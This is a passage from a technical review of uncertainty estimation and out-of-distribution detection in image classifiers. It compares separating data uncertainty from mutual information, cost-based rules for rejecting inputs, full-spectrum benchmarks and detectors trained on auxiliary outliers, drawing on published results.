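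With this method, uncertainty did fall as the data grew. It was also among the best at detection, along with an older method that imitates an ensemble, and the advantage was largest on CIFAR-100. However, one of the four outlier sets consisted of corrupted familiar images, so part of the score came from flagging images that a classifier should perhaps label. The method requires several training runs, and it works only if the retrained networks' predictions differ on novel images.

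### Do the two parts come apart?

If data uncertainty and mutual information measure different things, they should often rank images differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this for twelve methods that produce a distribution over class probabilities, including ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations and evidential networks. They measured the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

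Some correlation between the separated scores is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet, so a network has less data about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing models' epistemic estimates with disagreement among human annotators, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They argue that the usual way of splitting total uncertainty causes the rest of the correlation between the scores.

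For Dirichlet networks, the fixed target explains part of the problem. If every familiar image has the same precision, the mean alone determines both data uncertainty and mutual information. With two classes and a precision of 102, the output (101, 1) has a data uncertainty of 0.051 nats and a mutual information of 0.0041 nats. For (51, 51), the values are 0.688 and 0.0049. Both rise as the predicted class probabilities become more equal, so they rank familiar images in the same order.

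Two scores built separately were much less correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, and found a rank correlation of only 0.15. This supports the design of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which also measures ambiguity and familiarity separately, though DDU did worst in their detection test, with an AUROC of 67.5%. That test used corrupted ImageNet pictures as outliers, so it does not show how well DDU detects novel classes. The Mahalanobis score also had an advantage because it was tuned on the same corruptions at the same strength, and this advantage vanished when the corruption became stronger.

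Low correlation may also be the wrong criterion. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that each estimate should track its own kind of uncertainty (consistency) and stay unchanged when only the other kind changes (orthogonality). In an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate had both properties, but the estimate of data uncertainty was not orthogonal. Mutual information may therefore be usable even where the estimate of data uncertainty is not. DUL breaks orthogonality by design because its training raises mutual information while holding the prediction fixed, which lowers the estimate of data uncertainty.

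Toure and Stephens tested the same property by replacing between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, which should raise data uncertainty and leave model uncertainty unchanged. They divided the percentage change in mutual information by the percentage change in data uncertainty, so 0 means full separation and 1 means that both change by the same percentage. The best results came from low-rank Bayesian networks, which build each weight matrix from two smaller ones, when they were trained end to end. The absolute value of their ratio never exceeded 0.04 on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio reached about 0.1 for a full-rank Bayesian network and for Monte Carlo dropout. With a low-rank Bayesian layer on top of a frozen, pretrained network, it was between 0.74 and 1.83 on CIFAR-10.

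They conclude that the high correlations Mucsányi and colleagues found, starting from pretrained networks, reflect the training as much as the formula. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because their ratio compares averages over a test set, and two scores can respond differently to label noise on average while still ranking individual images alike. If the result holds more widely, the mutual information from post-hoc methods that add a Bayesian layer to frozen features may respond to noisy labels as well as to missing data.

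### Variance, mutual information and contributions by class

Mutual information is only one way to summarise disagreement between sampled networks. Toure and Stephens turned their approximation of it into a separate score for each class:

$$C_k(x) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu_k]}{2\,\bar\mu_k}$$

Each term is one class's contribution to the total. Dividing by the mean matters for rare classes, because if a class has an average probability of 0.01, its variance can't exceed about 0.01, however strongly the networks disagree.

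The scores were tested in two settings. The first used clothing pictures as familiar data and handwritten Japanese characters as novel data. The second used records of adult intensive-care patients as familiar data and records of newborns as novel data.

| Score | Clothing against characters, AUROC | Adults against newborns, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Sum of variances | 71.0% | 77.8% |
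| Mutual information | 72.4% | 80.2% |
| Sum of class contributions | 73.5% | 81.5% |

The approximation beat the exact quantity by about one point. On the patient records, this gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, and with an ensemble of five networks the last three scores were nearly equal (75.0%, 75.2% and 75.3%). The evidence that the new score is a better detector is therefore weak, but its separate terms are more useful. For the newborns, the contribution of the "survives" class rose 2.15-fold, while the "dies" class's contribution rose only 1.3-fold. A detector that used only the term for the class doctors worry about most would have had an AUROC of 74.0%.

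Variance can perform slightly better than mutual information. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) used each to decide which predictions to withhold on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. Averaged over six ways of sampling networks, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.9625 for a variance score and 0.9602 for mutual information, a tiny gap compared with the differences between sampling methods. The better score also depends on the task. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found mutual information more informative for detecting novel inputs and maximum probability better for catching errors.

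How the networks learn their uncertainty matters more than which of these formulas summarises it. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) used mutual information on the same patient records and changed only how they approximated the posterior. AUROC ranged from 63.4% to 80.2%, a spread of about 17 points, while the choice between variance, mutual information and class contributions made a difference of less than four points.

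### When a useful ranking is enough

A practitioner can reasonably reply that a detector only needs to rank novel inputs above familiar ones, which doesn't require a true measure of uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues also make this point and think it explains why evidential networks do well in detection tests. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score would not change it. FPR95 would not change either if the user reset the threshold.

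Moreover, the best possible detector is not a measure of uncertainty at all. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the best ranking comes from the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

which says how much more common an input is among the novel data than among the familiar data. The ratio does not depend on how much any network has learned, but it does depend on which novel data the tester chose. An honest measure of uncertainty could therefore lose to a score that happens to suit the benchmark. For this reason, a high AUROC is weak evidence that a score measures missing knowledge, and a low one is not proof that it doesn't.

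The reply works only when the score ranks inputs well, and for evidential models it often doesn't. In *probly*'s comparison with ImageNet as the familiar data, evidential networks and Posterior Networks were among the worst detectors. If the score has no reliable meaning, there is also little reason to expect a ranking that works on house numbers to work on an untested kind of input.

If we give up the claim that the scores measure what their names say, a hospital also could not use the average score to decide whether another thousand labelled scans would help, because the score might stay the same after the network had learned from them. The hospital could not reuse a threshold for a network trained with a different $\lambda$ either.

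DUL can work despite most of these drawbacks. Its KL term protects accuracy by acting on the class probabilities, whether or not differential entropy measures anything beyond the difference between familiar images and training outliers. But the name "distributional uncertainty" suggests that a high score means the network lacks knowledge about an image, which DUL's detection results do not establish.

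## Which inputs should be rejected

A hospital might want its classifier to reject scans that show none of the known conditions, scans that it would probably misclassify, or both. These aims require different scores, so a detector that suits one hospital may not suit another.

### The best rule for each aim

If the only aim is to reject novel classes, the best score is again the ratio of the novel density to the familiar density, $g(x) = p_{\text{novel}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$.

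Suppose the detector may reject at most 5% of familiar images. Rejecting all images in a small region around $x$ rejects familiar images in proportion to $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ and novel images in proportion to $p_{\text{novel}}(x)$. The detector therefore catches the most novel images within the 5% limit by rejecting the regions where the ratio $p_{\text{novel}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ is highest.

If the only aim is to avoid mistakes on familiar images, the best score is the expected error $r(x)$, the probability that the classifier's label for $x$ is wrong. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake and $c$ for rejecting a familiar image. The expected penalty for labelling $x$ is then $r(x)$, so the system should reject $x$ when $r(x) > c$. A threshold on $r(x)$ is also best when the user instead sets a maximum error rate or a minimum share of images to accept. *Optimal strategies for reject option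 classifiers* (2021) covers all three cases.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the rule for systems that have both aims. Let $\pi$ be the share of novel-class inputs and $m$ the extra cost of labelling one instead of rejecting it. Labelling $x$ is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{novel}}(x)\,m \;<\; (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x)\,c$$

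Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ shows that the system should reject $x$ when

$$r(x) + \frac{m\,\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > c$$

Users who cannot quantify how bad each kind of error is can instead limit the share of familiar images rejected and the share of novel images accepted. The best score still has the form $r(x) + \mu\,g(x)$, and the limits determine the weight $\mu$.

A network trained with DUL provides class probabilities for $r(x)$ and differential entropy as a stand-in for $g(x)$. Differential entropy only ranks images and is not a ratio, so the user has to choose the weight from examples. Setting a separate threshold for each score, as DDU's procedure suggests, is not quite the same as setting one for the weighted sum, because an image just inside both thresholds would pass even if its weighted sum is too high.

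### Three pictures and two sets of costs

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives one novel input for every ten familiar ones, so $\pi/(1-\pi) = 0.1$. In a photo-sorting app, labelling a truck as a cat is half as bad as confusing a cat with a dog ($m = 0.5$), and rejecting a pet photograph has a loss of $c = 0.3$. In an automatic pet door, letting in a wild animal is five times as bad as confusing a cat with a dog ($m = 5$), and rejecting a pet has a loss of $c = 0.5$.

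| Picture | Expected error | Density ratio | Score, photo app | Score, pet door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| Blurred animal, familiar but ambiguous | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.45 |
| Noisy cat, labelled correctly | 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.05 |

The app should reject only the blurred animal and the pet door should reject only the noisy cat, so no single ranking of the three pictures works for both.

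Rejecting a cat that the classifier has labelled correctly can be the right decision, because the system cannot verify that the input is a cat. With a density ratio of 4, about 29% of inputs that look like this one are novel. Labelling them all would give an average loss of 1.46 per input, compared with 0.36 for rejecting them.

The ratio of 4 is correct only if noisy pictures are rare among familiar inputs. If the door's camera works at night and noisy pictures of pets are 20 times as common, the ratio falls to 0.2 and the score to 0.15, so the door should accept the noisy cat. The right decision therefore depends on whether $p_{\text{ID}}$ describes the clean training images or the familiar images the system will receive.

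### Counting shifted images as familiar

In full-spectrum evaluation, a detector must reject images of novel classes while accepting both clean and covariate-shifted images of known classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced this test and argued that rejecting shifted images of known classes contradicts the goal of generalising beyond the training data. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet under this test.

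The losses are larger on the 200-class version. The table combines their standard results with the full-spectrum results in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaged over the two near-OOD sets. Gram statistics compare activation patterns in many layers with those of the training images.

| Score | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 83.3% | 54.4% |
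| Energy | 82.5% | 50.5% |
| Neighbour distance | 81.6% | 49.3% |
| Gram statistics | 67.7% | 61.2% |

Three of the four scores drop to about the level of guessing. Gram statistics, the weakest score in the standard test, become the strongest, though their 61% is still poor.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *ImageNet-OOD* that many detectors respond more to a change of appearance than to a new class. They selected 31,807 images of 637 novel classes from the same source as ImageNet, so that little besides the class would differ. When the task was to accept drawings of familiar objects and flag these novel photographs, the energy score had an AUROC of 39.9% and neighbour distance 26.3%. Both values are below 50%, so both methods usually scored the drawings as more novel than the photographs.

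A test on untrained networks suggests that some of this sensitivity does not come from what a classifier has learned. A network with random weights has no familiar classes, so every AUROC should be about 50%. AUROCs were about 50% for the novel photographs, but detectors tended to score blurred ImageNet pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

Data augmentation, which trains a classifier on altered copies of its images, helps in the full-spectrum test. The best near-OOD result on the full ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5 came from AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each image. With SHE, a score based on stored patterns of features, AugMix raised AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%. It also raised classification accuracy on the clean and shifted images together from 54.4% to 57.5%.

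Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept shifted images. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes three policies in the literature: accept them all, reject them all, or accept only those that the model labels correctly. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for flagging shifted images because they can make a network's output unreliable.

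The accuracy figures are evidence against both accepting all shifted images and rejecting all of them. An ordinary ImageNet classifier labels only 54.4% of the full-spectrum familiar images correctly, so a detector that accepted all of them would let through many mistakes. Rejecting every shifted image would discard many correct answers, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier still labels most noisy images correctly. The cost rule counts shifted images as familiar in $g(x)$ and rejects those whose expected error is too high. DUL's detection score rises with noise, so on its own it would probably do worse in a full-spectrum test than in the standard one.

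### Catching novel inputs and catching mistakes

Yang and colleagues also compared detectors on the two aims. The largest logit had an AUROC of 80.5% for separating ImageNet pictures from their novel images, against 79.8% for maximum softmax probability. When the detector had to accept only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, maximum softmax probability did better, with 86.9% against 84.1%. The two scores ranked novel images almost identically. The largest logit did better on the first aim because it ranked misclassified familiar images as more familiar than maximum softmax probability did, which hurts it on the second.

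Krumpl and colleagues found a sharper contrast among their 56 ResNet-50 networks. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for separating different groups of images.

| Score | Correctly labelled from mislabelled | Correctly labelled from novel | Mislabelled from novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Neighbour distance | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| Gram statistics | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

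Gram statistics are close to a pure novelty score. They detect novel images equally well whether or not the classifier labels the familiar images correctly, and they are useless for finding its mistakes. Maximum softmax probability works well for finding mistakes but often fails to distinguish them from novel images.

Franc and colleagues tested combinations of the two kinds of score. In an artificial problem with known densities, a system had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. The density ratio alone gave an error rate of 15.7% among accepted familiar inputs, and the best combination reduced it to 13.3%. The expected error alone could not meet both requirements.

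Combining the two scores reduced errors only slightly on real images. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data, CIFAR-100 as novel data and 80% of familiar images accepted, the error rate was 0.68% for maximum softmax probability, 0.67% for neighbour distance and 0.65% for both together. Few classification mistakes remained once a fifth of the familiar images had been rejected. The combination should help more when a system has to accept nearly every input or when its classifier is less accurate.

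### Do better classifiers detect better?

In Krumpl and colleagues' networks, detection improved with accuracy only up to the level reached by ordinary training. Across eight sets of novel images, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it. Users therefore can't reliably get the best detection by choosing the most accurate classifier.

Most of the less accurate networks had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, so the rising part of the pattern may reflect that training as much as accuracy. To explain the decline among the most accurate networks, Krumpl and colleagues point to strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits. This makes familiar and novel images overlap more. Detectors that depend on particular activation patterns, such as ReAct,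 which clips unusually high activations, lost the most performance, while Gram statistics lost almost none.

The match between training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor alone. The type of novel image accounted for 34%. A user who switches to a more accurate classifier should test the detector again, because neither the old results nor the new accuracy will predict how well it works.

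### What repeated human labels reveal

Part of the expected error may be unavoidable. If annotators split 60 to 40 over a blurred animal, even the best possible classifier is wrong 40% of the time. The expected error is $r(x) = a(x) + e(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the unavoidable part and $e(x)$ is the regret, the extra error that the actual classifier makes. Rejecting images with high regret makes sense when rejected images go to a person who would be just as unsure about the ambiguous ones.

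In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues derived the best rule for a user who limits both error and regret and wants to accept as many images as possible. Let $u$ and $v$ be the prices that these two limits put on a unit of error and a unit of regret. The system should accept an image when $u\,r(x) + v\,e(x)$ is low enough. Since $r = a + e$, this equals $u\,a(x) + (u+v)\,e(x)$, and dividing by $2u+v$ gives

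$$(1-\lambda)\,a(x) + \lambda\,e(x) \leq \tau, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u+v}{2u+v}$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The best score is therefore a weighted average of data uncertainty and regret, with $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. A user who limits only error weights them equally, which is the ordinary rule for avoiding mistakes, and a user who limits only regret ignores data uncertainty.

Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities, which ordinary datasets lack. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues estimated them from repeated human labels, using about fifty for each CIFAR-10 test image, several for each image in the eight DCIC datasets, and several age guesses for each face in APPA-REAL. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well each method's epistemic scores worked on four tasks, including active learning (choosing which images to label next). The table shows the rank correlations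 between tasks. The CIFAR-10 and APPA-REAL figures for detection use near-OOD sets.

| Tasks compared | CIFAR-10 | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and detection | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Detection and active learning | 0.34 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| Regret and avoiding mistakes | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Random variation in training does not fully explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10, because the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93. But with fourteen methods, a correlation below about 0.54 is not significantly different from zero, so the weak agreements cannot be ranked reliably from the table. The correlation between regret and detection also depends on the loss. The CIFAR-10 figures use cross-entropy, and with two other losses the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.53.

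Even the true regret worked poorly for choosing which images to label. On DCIC it did about as well as choosing at random, or worse, while the entropy of the network's prediction generally did better. A label is most useful when it improves predictions for many other images, and high regret on one image does not guarantee that.

The strong agreement in the last row depends on the data. On most of these datasets, the images with high error also have high regret. When networks learned from the full set of human labels, regret made up less of their error, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25 on one DCIC dataset of tree photographs.

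### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that using a classifier for detection is a mistake in principle. An uncertainty score measures how uncertain the network is about which known label fits, and a feature score measures how unusual the image's features are, but neither shows whether the image comes from a different source. For example, many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so their labels are uncertain even though the images are familiar. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 60%. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and a feature-distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

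They raise a related objection to weight uncertainty. As the training set grows, the posterior narrows and networks sampled from it agree more, but a truck is still a novel input to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. In a test with a last-layer Laplace approximation, detection worsened with more training data, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

Even a perfect estimate of the familiar data's density would not be enough to decide which inputs to reject. In one of the paper's examples, familiar and novel inputs are drawn from normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. The ratio of the novel density to the familiar density is $e^{2x-2}$, which rises with $x$. A detector that uses only the familiar density flags −3 as readily as 3, although −3 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 85.5%, compared with 92.1% for a detector that uses the ratio.

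Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues agree that the density ratio, unlike epistemic uncertainty, does not vanish as data accumulate. But they add that the best score changes when a system has to classify inputs as well as detect novel ones. Label uncertainty is then the right measure for one of the two terms, so it is the wrong measure only when the system's sole task is to detect novelty.

Li and colleagues are right that a classifier gives no guarantee of detecting novel inputs, but calling the whole approach fundamentally flawed is too strong. Gram statistics, which are computed from an ordinary classifier's activations, separated novel images from familiar ones with an AUROC of about 90%, whether or not the labels were right. Li and colleagues' measurements also suggest that good features contain much of the necessary information. They trained a linear detector on the features of both ImageNet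 and ImageNet-OOD images. With the largest network tested, the detector's AUROC was just under 95%, while existing scores did much worse. Much of that gap comes from not knowing in advance which features will distinguish the novel images.

### What auxiliary outliers teach a detector

Auxiliary outliers supply that knowledge, but only for one kind of novel input. Suppose a two-way classifier learns from equal numbers of familiar images and outliers. With enough data and flexibility, cross-entropy training leads it to give an image a probability of being an outlier of

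$$\frac{p_{\text{aux}}(x)}{p_{\text{aux}}(x) + p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{aux}}$ is the density of the training outliers. This ranks images by $p_{\text{aux}}/p_{\text{ID}}$, which is the best possible ranking if future novel inputs resemble the training outliers and may be a bad one if they don't. In the example with normal distributions, a detector trained on outliers with mean 2 has an AUROC of 92.1% on new outliers of the same kind. On outliers with mean −2, its AUROC is 7.9%, because it treats them as more familiar than the familiar data.

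Li and colleagues found a milder version of this in images. They trained a network on two familiar classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra "none" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Choosing features by hand had the same weakness. The features that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD made a distance score worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals.

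The benchmark results fit this pattern. In OpenOOD v1.5, training on TIN-597 with the uniform penalty raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 80.3% to 88.3%. One of the two near-OOD test sets was TinyImageNet, which resembles TIN-597 although the classes differ. The gain on far-OOD sets was smaller, from 77.8% to 81.4%. Neighbour distance reached 82.4% on those sets without training on any outliers.

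DUL has the same dependence because it also learns its detection score from outliers. A user who can predict what will turn up, such as the animals that live near the pet door, can choose outliers to match. Otherwise, it is best to test the detector on novel images from a source not used in training.

The choice of training outliers matters most when it is very harmful to classify a novel input instead of rejecting it. In the photo app, $g(x)$ has a weight of only 0.05, so a detector that misjudges an unfamiliar kind of image does limited harm. In the pet door, the weight is ten times larger, and the decision depends mainly on $g(x)$, which is learned from the outliers.
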